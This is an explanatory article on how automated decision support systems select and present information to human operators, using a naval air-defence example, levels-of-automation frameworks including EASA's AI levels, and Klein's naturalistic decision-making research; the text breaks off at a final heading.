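# How automated decision support systems should select and present information to human operators

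## What does a decision support system do to information before a person sees it?

A decision support system is software that prepares information or advice for a decision that a person makes. The operator is the person who uses the output to decide or act. Air traffic controllers, naval officers, power plant crews and doctors work with such systems. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of human factors rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also calls them decision aids and notes that they can narrow the alternatives to a few or suggest a preferred one. Even a system that gives no advice puts some items at the top, makes some brighter, leaves some out or merges several into one number before the operator sees the information.

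### Forty aircraft on one screen

Suppose an air-defence officer in the combat information centre of a warship off a busy coast sees forty aircraft on her screen. Each is a track, a radar contact that the ship's computers number and follow. The computers hold six readings for each track: where the aircraft probably took off, how its transponder answers the ship's identification signal, its altitude, its speed, its distance from the nearest commercial air route, and the type of radar it is using. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) lists all six among the cues that US Navy personnel use to judge a threat. A cue is a piece of information that helps a person recognise what kind of situation they face. The raw data are the readings before the system ranks, hides, merges or interprets them.

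Track 23 is an aircraft that took off from an airfield shared by airliners and the air force. Its transponder gives a civilian reply. It is descending through 9,000 feet at 250 knots, eight miles outside the air route. It may be an airliner avoiding a storm. According to the morning's intelligence briefing, there are fighters at the same airfield. Someone wrote this on the whiteboard behind the officer, but nobody has typed it into the computer.

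The system can treat these data in seven ways.

If the system shows everything, all forty tracks appear with equal prominence and with all their raw data. The officer can check any reading against any other, but she gets no help in finding Track 23, and she may not use the data even though it is on the screen. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) remark in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that most accident investigations find some version of the same problem: the necessary data was physically there, but no one could assemble it into a picture of what was going on.

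Ranking puts the tracks in order without removing any. Liebhaber and Feher propose a priority list that runs from the most to the least threatening track and gives each one's number, bearing, aircraft type and threat rating. The officer can scroll down to Track 23 at place 27 and open it. However, a list shows less than a map, since two aircraft flying as a pair may be twenty places apart. Without the ratings, she also could not tell whether the difference in threat between places 5 and 6 is large or trivial.

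Highlighting makes selected items stand out while everything else stays visible. Suppose the system draws a bright ring round the six tracks with the highest ratings. The officer can still read the other thirty-four and compare them with the six, but the ring doesn't show why the system chose those six. *Human Cognition and Information Display in C3I System Tasks* (Howell, Lane and Holden, 1988), a review of research for the US Army, points out that highlighting makes relevant items easier to tell from irrelevant ones but also adds to the total information on the display.

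Dimming creates a similar contrast without adding anything to the display. The system makes the low-rated tracks fainter and leaves the rest unchanged. Track 23 is now a grey mark. She can still look at all its raw data, but she may be slower to notice a change, such as a turn toward the ship.

Filtering shows only selected items. Thirty tracks disappear, including Track 23, and ten remain. The officer can check those ten as thoroughly as before, but she cannot check the filter's choice, because anything that might count against it is off the screen. Unless the display gives a count, she may not know how much is missing. A button that brings the thirty back would help, but Howell and colleagues note that access on demand gives the operator one more decision to make, which is whether to ask. Filtering an alarm or alert is called suppression. For example, the usual warning tone does not sound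 when Track 23 comes within thirty miles.

Integration combines several data items into one value, picture or summary, in this case a threat score. In Liebhaber and Feher's model, the score starts from a baseline for the presumed type of aircraft, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and each reading raises or lowers it. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. Suppose, taking only the speed value from their model, that Track 23 starts at 1.5 as a presumed airliner, gains 0.2 for its speed and 0.9 for descending outside the air route, and loses 0.6 for its civilian reply, which gives a score of 2.0. A military jet flying away from the ship could also score 2.0, from a much higher baseline. An officer who sees only scores can compare forty aircraft very quickly, but she cannot tell these two apart or see that Track 23's score depends on the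 presumption that it is an airliner.

A recommendation is an action the system proposes, as distinct from its description of the situation. In the extreme case, the system shows only the recommendation, and the officer sees just an instruction to warn Track 31 by radio. She can still ask whether a radio warning is sensible and takes little effort, but she cannot check whether Track 31 is the right aircraft, how the system rated the other thirty-nine, or which actions it passed over. The FAA advises against going this far and says decision aids should provide data for judgements, not commands that the user must execute.

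The treatments differ in how much of the officer's work they take over, which researchers describe in terms of stages and levels of automation. Most displays will combine several treatments. Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display ranks the tracks in one window and combines each track's readings into a rating. When the officer selects a track, a second window lists its readings, with the less important ones in fainter type. A middle panel shows the raw data, and bars on either side show how much each reading raises or lowers the rating, so an officer who doubts the 2.0 rating can see within seconds where it came from.

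The FAA similarly asks, in general terms, that operators be able to see or call up the underlying data when an aid works from derived data. It also asks designers to present only the information essential to the immediate task. Both requests are reasonable, but the second favors showing less information, which works against the first.

### Why someone has to select

If the system shows everything in full, the officer has to do the selecting. Six readings for each of forty tracks make 240 items. Reading them all at one second each takes four minutes, by which time a jet at 500 knots has covered about 33 nautical miles and the first readings are out of date. The officer also has work besides reading the screen. Liebhaber and Feher describe a typical US Navy combat information centre as having more than twenty consoles and up to eight display formats, with a team that also listens to voice messages,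 keeps track of available resources, prepares situation reports and copies critical data onto a whiteboard or notepad.

Human limits make those four minutes hard to shorten. Visual search takes time, and irrelevant items can slow it. Howell and colleagues sort the suspected causes into three groups: an irrelevant item can look like the one the person wants, prompt a conflicting response, or compete for attention. Working memory, which holds information while people use it, is far too small for forty altitudes. Attending to one aircraft also leaves less attention for the others. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can acquire and interpret.

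Howell and colleagues caution that the traditional theories behind these limits may give only a lower bound on what carefully chosen and highly trained operators can manage. But even an officer who reads twice as fast needs two minutes for a full pass.

The officer is trying to use the readings to build situation awareness, which Endsley's model divides into three levels of perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) gives the example of an air traffic controller, who perceives where an aircraft is, comprehends its intended course and what the weather means for it, and projects whether it will meet another aircraft. For Track 23, the officer perceives that the aircraft is at 9,000 feet and descending, comprehends that this is odd for an airliner so far outside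 the route, and projects where it will be in three minutes. Highlighting helps mainly with perceiving. A threat score provides part of the comprehension, which saves the officer work but also means she has not reasoned through that part herself.

Workload is the demand that the officer's tasks make on her attention and mental capacity at a given moment. Situation awareness draws on the same capacity, so a heavier task leaves less for keeping track of the situation. People who complain of data overload often mean what Woods and colleagues call a workload bottleneck, with too many items to examine in the time available. Software can relieve the bottleneck, but it can also make it worse if the officer has to set up, query and second-guess the software when she is busiest.

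### Misses, false alarms and the errors that follow

A system that selects information can miss an item that matters, by leaving it out or playing it down, or raise a false alarm by flagging one that does not. People make the same errors unaided. Liebhaber and Feher trace the US Navy's interest in decision support to two incidents in the late 1980s. The crew of the USS Stark failed to identify a threat, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for one and shot it down.

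With imperfect evidence, a designer who wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms, and when real threats are rare the price is steep. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ship meets 5,000 harmless aircraft for every hostile one, and that the system flags 99% of hostile aircraft and 2% of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile is then

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.02 × 5,000) ≈ 0.01,

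or about one in a hundred. A stricter threshold might cut the flags on harmless aircraft to 0.2% and the detection of hostile ones to 80%. A flag would then be right about 7% of the time, and the system would miss one hostile aircraft in five. The FAA draws the practical consequence: when an alarm is probably false, users tend to ignore it, mistrust it or turn it off.

The effect of a selector's error depends partly on how the operator uses the selector. Operators show automation bias when they rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring software, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' definition of the bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". European law has adopted the term, and according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk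 AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of this tendency, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when the officer never opens Track 23 because it has no ring. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it, as when she warns off Track 31 while its raw data, two inches away, show an airliner on schedule. The FAA observes that simple rules of thumb usually serve people well, and an officer who rechecked every rating would lose the time the ratings save, so it would be unfair to call the habit behind these errors laziness.

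Both definitions assume that the operator had something to check, as the officer does when the system highlights or dims information. When the system filters information, anything it misses becomes an omission by the officer, however vigilant she is. If it shows only a recommendation instead of the raw data, she can follow wrong advice without committing a commission error in the strict sense, because nothing available to her contradicts it. In both cases the fault lies with the design, and training the officer to be more sceptical will do little to fix it.

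### Sorting relevant from irrelevant in advance

A perfect selector would avoid most of these problems, but Woods and colleagues argue that one is hard to build because the significance of a piece of data depends on context as well as the data itself. In their example, a message that a valve is closed may be a routine status report, but it reveals a fault if the valve should be open in the current mode of operation. If the valve sits on the path that feeds a reservoir, the message means that the path is unavailable, and how much that matters depends on whether another path exists and whether anyone needs the reservoir now. Later events can also change the value of old data. Reports about Laurent Kabila's ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders looked minor to anyone following Zaire until he emerged as the leader of the rebellion there in 1997.

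In 1988, Howell and colleagues raised a related doubt about battlefield displays meant to give a commander only the minimum information needed to respond. Designing such a display requires fairly precise knowledge of what the commander needs at each point, which designers took largely from a logical analysis of how a typical engagement unfolds. Howell and colleagues saw no reliable way to predict what an individual would need in a particular situation.

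In the journal version of their report, Woods and colleagues say that any solution to data overload must organise information before selecting from it. An officer looking at all forty marks can see that one has drifted out of a stream of airliners, and then decide to look closer. A filter that tests tracks one at a time makes its selection before she can see any stream.

The rating of 2.0 for Track 23 is reasonable given the system's data. The note on the whiteboard changes what the shared airfield means, but only the officer could connect the note with the airfield, and only if Track 23 is still on her screen. The system has to judge what is relevant before she understands the situation, and her understanding depends on what it shows her.

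## How are degrees of automation described, and where does information selection fit?

Calling a system automated or manual doesn't distinguish a display that circles six aircraft from one that hides thirty. Researchers have developed finer descriptions since the 1970s, most of which derive from a scale that had little to do with displays.

### Ten levels of choosing

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms. An operator might steer an arm through every movement, or tell a computer to pick up an object and let the software control the movements. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing such work between the operator and the computer. Later writers mostly use the wording in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels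 of human interaction with automation*, which is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
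| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The scale ranks levels of automation by how much of the choice of action the computer makes. In the air-defence example, Track 31 is approaching the officer's ship. At level 2 the computer lists every response open to her, and at level 4 it proposes a radio warning. At level 6 it will send the warning after, say, ten seconds unless she stops it. At levels 7 to 9 it sends the warning without giving her a veto, and these levels differ only in what it tells her afterwards.

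Information therefore first appears at the scale's higher levels, as a report on something the computer has already done. Levels 2 and 3 differ in how many possible actions the computer leaves out, not in how many facts about the situation it leaves out. A computer that hid thirty of the forty aircraft but left every decision to the officer would be at level 1, the same level as a computer that showed her all forty.

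According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook by Sheridan, he and Verplank created the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never intended its levels as guidance for design.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber published an alternative in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split the work into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each of their ten levels, from manual control to full automation, assigns each function to the person, the computer or both. At level 5, which they call decision support, the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer carries it out.

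Thirty people worked at various levels of automation in a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Having the computer carry out actions improved performance the most while everything worked, but it made recovery harder after a failure. A single rating from 1 to 10 would not have been enough to predict this result, because it depended on which function the computer had taken over.

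Splitting automation into functions still does little to distinguish ways of selecting information. The person and the computer share monitoring at every level from 2 to 9, so a designer could replace highlighting with a strict filter without changing the level.

### Four stages of work

Parasuraman and colleagues treated handling information as separate from making decisions and acting on them. They began with a deliberately simple account of human information processing, in which a person senses something, interprets it with the help of working memory, decides what to do and acts. A machine can take over part of each step, so a system has four levels of automation, one for each step, instead of the single level on the older scale.

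The first stage is information acquisition. At a low level, a machine moves a sensor, for example to track a target with radar. At a moderate level, it organises incoming information, for example by ranking items by priority or highlighting some of them. Filtering is a higher level because, unlike organising and highlighting, it doesn't leave the raw data visible. Parasuraman and colleagues expected this difference to matter to the operator, and advised designers to keep the raw data accessible.

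Information analysis comes next. At a low level of automation, software extrapolates, for instance by drawing a line to where Track 23 will be in three minutes. At a higher level, it combines several readings into one value, such as the threat score of 2.0. At a still higher level, it summarises data according to the user's context.

The ten-level scale applies to decision selection more or less unchanged. A system that only recommends an action is at level 4, and one that will also carry out the action if the operator approves is at level 5.

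Action implementation means carrying out whatever the person or the machine has chosen. The paper's everyday example is a photocopier, which may leave sorting, collating and stapling to the user or do some of them itself. On the ship, the officer might read out a radio warning or press one key to send it.

Most of the seven treatments of Track 23 fit easily into this model. Dimming belongs with highlighting, and suppression with filtering. Ranking is harder to place. Software can list aircraft by distance straight from the radar readings, but to list them by threat it must first calculate a threat score for each. It therefore has to do part of the analysis before what the model counts as acquisition.

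The same is true of any filter that removes items because they seem irrelevant. The score for Track 23 depends on the presumption that it is an airliner. If that presumption is wrong, software that only displays the score shows the officer a misleading number beside the aircraft, while software that also filters by the score removes the aircraft from the display. A designer should therefore describe both how the software judges relevance and how that judgment changes the display.

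### How the model chooses a level

The 2000 paper also sets out a procedure. The designer decides which of the four stages to automate, picks a provisional level for each, then tests the choice against two sets of criteria and revises it as often as necessary.

The designer first considers how the proposed level will affect human performance, including the operator's mental workload and situation awareness, and whether it will encourage complacency or let skills fade from lack of use. These effects can rule out levels that are too low as well as too high. Too little automation may leave the officer with 240 readings that take four minutes to read, while too much may lead her to stop noticing things that the software has always flagged for her.

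Only a design that passes this test goes on to the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. Parasuraman and colleagues treat risk as the severity of an error's consequences multiplied by its probability. The order matters because even a perfectly reliable system can fail the human performance test if it leaves the operator unable to take over when she has to.

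Their worked example is air traffic control. They support high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the system proves reliable. They accept high levels for decisions only where the risk is low. In riskier cases, such as having an aircraft climb through the altitude of nearby traffic, the computer may suggest an option but the controller should choose.

That advice is easy to read as permission to filter freely, since filtering is automation of acquisition. A great deal depends on what "reliable" means. The stricter threshold in the earlier air-defence example detected 80% of hostile aircraft and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones, with 5,000 harmless aircraft for every hostile one. Suppose that the system hides every aircraft it doesn't flag. The chance that a hidden aircraft is hostile is

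0.20 / (0.20 + 0.998 × 5,000) ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 25,000. Judged by the aircraft it hides, the filter is almost never wrong. It also hides one hostile aircraft in five. A designer who took the first figure as the measure of reliability would approve the filter, and one who multiplied the second by the cost of a missile hit would probably go back to highlighting.

### Two systems, stage by stage

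The threat display that Liebhaber and Feher proposed for the US Navy is worth comparing with TCAS, the collision avoidance system in airliners, which tracks nearby aircraft by querying their transponders.

| Stage | Naval threat display | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Ranks the tracks and prints less important readings in fainter type | Usually shows only traffic within about 2,700 feet above or below |
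| Analysis | Combines readings into a threat rating and shows what raised or lowered it | Combines distance and closing speed into a predicted time to closest approach |
| Decision | Leaves the response to the officer (level 1) | Tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed (level 4) |
| Action | Leaves it to the officer | Usually leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot |

The profiles show that TCAS filters information, while the naval display ranks and dims it. TCAS also proposes an action, while the naval display stops at an assessment. A single instruction suits the cockpit better than the combat information centre because the pilot has only seconds to respond and few useful manoeuvres to choose from.

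The profile also omits the rules, training and liability that surround the software, which may determine how much choice the operator has. TCAS is at level 4, where the computer suggests an action, but international rules require pilots to follow its instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots therefore have much less choice than other people whose computers suggest an action.

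### Degree of automation

Comparing many systems is awkward when each is described by four levels, so Wickens and colleagues later merged stages and levels into one ordering, the degree of automation. The degree is higher when a given stage is automated at a higher level, or when comparable automation is applied to a later stage. A 2014 meta-analysis used this ordering to pool experiments on very different tasks.

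By these rules, TCAS has a higher degree of automation than the naval display because it does at least as much in acquisition, about as much in analysis, and more in decision selection. The rules only put the systems in order. They can't show that TCAS is twice as automated, or that the step from ranking to filtering is as large as the step from one suggestion to automatic execution.

The rules conflict, and so cannot rank two systems, when one has the higher level of automation at an early stage and the other has the higher level at a later stage.

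Suppose two ships face the same forty aircraft. The computer on the *Filter* hides thirty of them, including Track 23, and recommends nothing. The computer on the *Adviser* shows all forty with their raw data and recommends a radio warning to Track 31. The *Filter* has the higher level of acquisition, while the *Adviser* has the higher level of decision selection, which is the later stage. The *Filter* therefore ranks higher under the first rule and the *Adviser* under the second, and neither rule overrides the other.

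Adding up points doesn't show whether the *Filter* or the *Adviser* is more automated. If strict filtering is four steps above no automation of acquisition, and a single suggestion is three steps above no automation of decisions, the *Filter* scores 4 and the *Adviser* 3. But if a step in decision selection counts one and a half times as much, the *Adviser* scores 4.5, which is higher than the *Filter*. The model has no such weights, and the steps are only ranks, so there is no good reason to add them.

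The two officers nevertheless face different risks. If Track 23 is hostile and the software has misclassified it, the officer using the *Filter* has nothing on her screen that could correct the mistake. The officer using the *Adviser* can still find Track 23, although the recommendation may have drawn her attention to Track 31. If the software is wrong about Track 31, the officer using the *Adviser* may follow bad advice, but she has the readings that contradict it. The *Filter* gives no advice about Track 31.

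A system that makes no recommendations is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice. Whether officers do better with the *Filter* or the *Adviser* depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs, how much harm it does and how often people catch it, all of which need to be measured by experiment.

Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg's Level of Automation Taxonomy (2012), written for European air traffic management, classifies information filtering and highlighting by who sets the criteria and whether the user can see them. At a middle level, the software follows the user's own settings. At a higher level, it follows criteria that designers fixed in advance but that the user can see, and at the highest level, the user cannot see the fixed criteria. An officer who has set her display to hide everything above 30,000 feet knows what kind of aircraft is missing, but she would not know if a hidden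 rule produced the same screen.

### The levels that European regulators use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its classification of AI applications on the four-stage model. Its March 2024 concept paper lists sublevels 1A to 3B. A newer summary, EASA (2026), *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, adds a Level 0 below them.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the end user |
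|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acquires and analyses information with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Not stated |
| 1A | Supports the user in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user in making a decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it after an alert | Limited |
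| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

These levels may still change. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA (2026) then released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. The draft adds guidance for Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent.

For information selection, the important boundary is between 1A and 1B. According to the 2024 paper, 1A covers any augmentation of the information presented to the user, from organising it by some criterion to predicting and integrating it. Ranking, highlighting and the threat score are therefore all 1A. Filtering would presumably be 1A too, though the paper doesn't mention it at this boundary. Support for choosing among actions is 1B, even when the system presents only some of the possible actions,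 so 1B combines levels 2, 3 and 4 of the older scale.

EASA's scheme therefore does rank the two ships, placing the *Filter* at level 1A and the *Adviser* at the higher level 1B. It can do so because its levels depend only on how far the software has moved towards making and executing the decision. They don't account for the thirty aircraft missing from one screen.

The column on authority also doesn't account for information selection. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The officer using the *Filter* has full authority in this sense, since no software can veto her decisions, and she would still have it if the filter showed her two aircraft, or none.

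This matters because the AI level helps determine which of EASA's objectives a developer has to meet. The objectives also depend on an assurance level, which EASA sets according to how serious a failure would be, so a filter that could contribute to an accident should face stricter demands whatever its AI level. The 2026 summary adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask what decision or action a system may influence. A regulator who asked the makers of the *Filter* that question would soon learn about the hidden aircraft, which they could not do from the AI level alone.

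Level 0 is the harder case. A learned filter might discard radar returns before the display software receives them. It would meet one condition for Level 0, because no operator interacts with it directly, but it should fail the other, because the discarded returns may affect what the officer decides. However, a blog post on the draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), distinguishes Levels 0 and 1 solely by whether a user is in direct contact with the AI. If EASA's final text does the same, the filter could be classed as Level 0, the lowest level, even though it is the kind an officer is least likely to know about.

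### Do levels help anyone design a system?

Kaber, who had helped to create one of the scales, became a prominent critic of the approach. His 2018 paper on the "presumptive aspects" of such frameworks opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. A level describes how designers intend to divide the work, not what people do once they have the system. At level 4, for example, the computer suggests and the person decides, but one officer working at that level may compare the suggestion with every track while another accepts it within a second.

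In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarised the remedy as descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels of automation, which could then support more detailed design frameworks. He had tried this on the levels of driving automation that the engineering society SAE published in 2014. He proposed repairing the levels rather than abandoning them.

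In a published reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of this but were more doubtful that levels could help designers at all. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems designers face in real operating environments. They read Kaber as suggesting that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which would explain a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. A power plant crew, for example, talks, follows procedures and divides up its work, and a four-stage model of one person's mind leaves out most of that.

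Wickens defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). The defence centres on a trade-off. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance tends to improve and workload tends to fall, but people lose situation awareness and cope worse when the automation fails. Wickens argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

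That defence is fair but limited. The trade-off gives designers a prediction they can test, which a set of labels does not, and a reason to study failures as well as normal operation. But it applies only to systems that can be ranked by degree of automation, and systems like the *Filter* and the *Adviser* can't be.

Levels of automation lead designers to ask how much of the work to hand over. In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed asking instead how the person and the machine depend on each other while they do the work. In their method, interdependence analysis, the designer breaks a task into the capacities it requires. For each capacity, a table records whether the person or the machine can perform it alone, how reliably, and whether the other could help. The designer then works out what each must be able to observe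 and predict about the other, and what each must be able to direct the other to do.

In the Track 23 example, one capacity the task requires is connecting the briefing about fighters with the aircraft's airfield, which only the officer can do. A designer could derive three requirements from that row of the table. The officer must be able to see Track 23 and its airfield, anticipate which aircraft the software will play down, and tell the software that departures from this airfield deserve more attention today.

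None of these requirements follows from placing the system at level 1A or level 4. They rule out the *Filter* in its current form but allow highlighting, ranking and even a recommendation.

The method takes more effort than picking a level, and a table for a whole combat information centre would be very long. Unlike Wickens's trade-off, it gives no general prediction, so a designer who finishes one table has learned little about the next system. Its greatest weakness is that it depends on the knowledge of whoever fills in the table. A designer who didn't know that officers link briefings to airfields would leave out the row about Track 23 and see no objection to the filter.

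## What information do experienced people use when they decide?

To fill in an interdependence table, a designer has to know what information experienced people use. Experienced people often can't describe this, because much of their knowledge has become automatic. Since the 1980s, researchers in naturalistic decision making have tried to recover this knowledge by studying how they decide in real work under time pressure and uncertainty.

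The field took shape in 1989, when the US Army Research Institute sponsored a workshop of more than thirty researchers in Dayton, Ohio. The resulting book, *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), focuses on situations where people who know their work must react to changing conditions, with poorly defined goals and tasks. Most earlier research had concentrated on the moment when one person weighs a fixed set of options against clear goals.

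A display should set out the possible actions and their merits if an officer decides by comparing them, but it should help her see the cues if she decides by recognising what kind of situation she is in.

### Interviews about one difficult event

The psychologist Gary Klein warned system designers in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1993), a report for the US Department of Defense, that general questions about a job tend to produce general and idealised answers. The critical decision method instead limits the interview to one unusual event that required skill.

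The interviewer goes through the event four times. The person first tells the story briefly, then places it on a timeline, which exposes inconsistencies. On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each decision and asks what the person was seeing and hearing, what the goals were at that moment, and whether the decision would have changed if some key feature had been different. On the last pass, the person says where a novice might have missed a cue or misread events. One incident takes 45 minutes to an hour.

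On the first pass, an officer describing Track 23 might say only that the aircraft "looked wrong". On the third, the officer might mention the shared airfield and the note on the whiteboard, and on the fourth, that a newcomer wouldn't have connected them.

Beth Crandall and Roberta Calderwood used the method with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it, but they attributed this to experience or intuition. When asked about particular babies, they described the cues they had noticed, some of which had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature. The head of the unit then asked Crandall to teach the cues to the same nurses she had learned them from.

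*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that a few of those cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A designer who relied on the adult signs would have highlighted some wrong cues.

### From cues to a first workable action

Klein's best-known model came from interviews with fireground commanders, who lead the crews at a fire. The commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to save time by comparing only two. In *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, Klein (1997) reports that the study covered more than 30 incidents and 156 decision points, and that over 80% of the decisions took less than a minute.

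The recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people make decisions. Klein and colleagues' book opens with a firefighting scenario that shows the steps. A commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building and sees no smoke or flames at the front. He walks round the side and sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is on fire.

These cues let the commander recognise a familiar type of situation, presumably a fire that has started low and could climb. In Klein's model, someone who recognises a situation also knows which goals make sense, which further cues to watch, what to expect next and what people typically do in such a case. The commander sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above.

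That action makes sense only if the fire is still below them. The crew reports that it has already passed the second floor, which contradicts the expectation. Back at the front, he sees smoke pouring from the eaves. This is now a different type of situation, with a different goal. He calls in a second unit and tells the crew to stop fighting the fire and search for people room by room. They get everyone out, though the fire guts the building.

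If the stakes are high or the action is complicated, the decision maker first imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he foresees a problem, he tries to fix the plan, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action. He chooses the first one that should work, without checking whether a better one exists.

Klein cites a study by Kaempf and colleagues in which naval officers gave similar accounts of 78 decisions in air-defence incidents. The officers adopted 78% of the actions without deliberate evaluation, tested 18% by mental simulation, and compared the merits of different actions in only 4% of cases. The hard part was usually working out what was going on.

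### The F-4s that came too close

Klein's 1993 report includes an incident from the Persian Gulf in 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war. A US cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship in daylight when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle the end of their runway. Each orbit brought them closer to the ships. They switched on their search radars, and then the leader switched on the radar used to lock on to a target before firing. The rules of engagement treated this as a hostile act, so the cruiser's commander could have shot them down.

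The commander tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack, but their behavior didn't fit. An attacker wouldn't fly in plain view and reveal himself by using his radar. These pilots left their radars on even when they were circling away from the cruiser, although the Iranians had trouble maintaining the sets and normally used them as little as possible. The commander could easily imagine pilots doing all of this to harass him.

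The commander still prepared for the possibility that he was wrong. He broke the radar locks, sent radio warnings, set a minimum range and told his crew to watch for a sudden swerve, which might mean that a fighter had released a missile. One officer considered firing chaff, strips of material that distract a missile's radar. He imagined how that would play out and dropped the idea, because the cruiser lay between the fighters and the flagship and the chaff might send a missile into the flagship. Eventually the F-4s flew off. Klein acknowledges that even in hindsight nobody can say whether the commander was right to hold his fire.

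Which readings mattered depended on the question. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of attackers would lock on with their radar, and so would 80% of pilots who only wanted to harass. The lock then favours attack by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. Suppose also that 5% of attackers but 50% of harassers would leave their radars on while flying away. Leaving the radar on then favours harassment by a factor of ten. But if the question had been whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner, the lock would have shown that it was a fighter, since airliners carry no such radar.

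The commander didn't calculate any of this, and Klein rejects decision analysis as a description of how he decided. The numbers only illustrate the point Woods and colleagues made with their valve example, that what a reading means depends on its context. A threat score like the one in Liebhaber and Feher's model would probably have risen as the F-4s closed in and locked on. The best evidence against an attack was their wasteful use of radar, which the commander could recognize as evidence only because he knew about the Iranians' maintenance problems.

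### The explanation selects the data

Klein and colleagues later developed this idea into the data/frame account of sensemaking, the effort to understand what is going on. A frame is a person's current explanation of the situation, such as a story, a map or a familiar pattern. The person forms a frame from a few data, then uses it to decide what else to look for, what to ignore and how to interpret new data. New data may add detail to the frame or cast doubt on it. If they cast doubt on it, the person explains the misfit away, repairs the frame or looks for another one.

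Klein wrote in 1997 that there is "no basic level of data", because the relevant data depend on how a person understands the situation. He was criticising the belief that people start with data and build up to information, then knowledge, then understanding, and he cited a 1996 paper by Endsley and Robertson as an example. He overstated the contrast, since goals and expectations also direct attention in Endsley's model. If Klein is right, though, the designer's job is harder, because software can't safely tidy the data before the operator has some understanding of the situation.

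A medical scenario in Klein and colleagues' book shows how much the frame can matter. A banker has attacks of agonising pain in the lower left side of his face. The emergency physician suspects a psychosomatic cause and so treats the stress of the man's work as the important fact. A dentist replaces two deteriorating fillings, even though they are on the lower right side. An endodontist treats the root of a third tooth. The pain gets worse. A neurologist then recognises trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes. A display that gave the dentist a better view of the man's teeth wouldn't have helped.

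People can also hold on to a frame for too long. Klein cites Marvin Cohen's argument that explaining away some contradictory evidence is reasonable, since gauges do fail, but that people under stress may lose count of how often they have done it. Klein suggests displays that help operators notice when discrepancies add up. Software that hid readings because they didn't fit the current explanation would make this harder to notice.

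The USS Vincennes's shooting down of the Iranian airliner is a disputed example. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Some behavioural scientists told a committee of Congress that the crew had seen what they expected to see. Klein blames the display. Altitude appeared as a four-digit number among many others on a side screen, and a crew member had to stare at it for 5 to 10 seconds to make out a trend. He also says the crew may have called up another aircraft's data by mistake.

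Klein doubts that a correct reading would have saved the airliner, because so much else fitted an attack. The airliner had taken off late, during a battle with gunboats, it was off the centre line of its air route and it didn't answer radio warnings. Klein thinks the commander was probably building a story, as the other commander had done with the F-4s, but this time the more plausible story was false.

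### Faint cues, missing events and changing relevance

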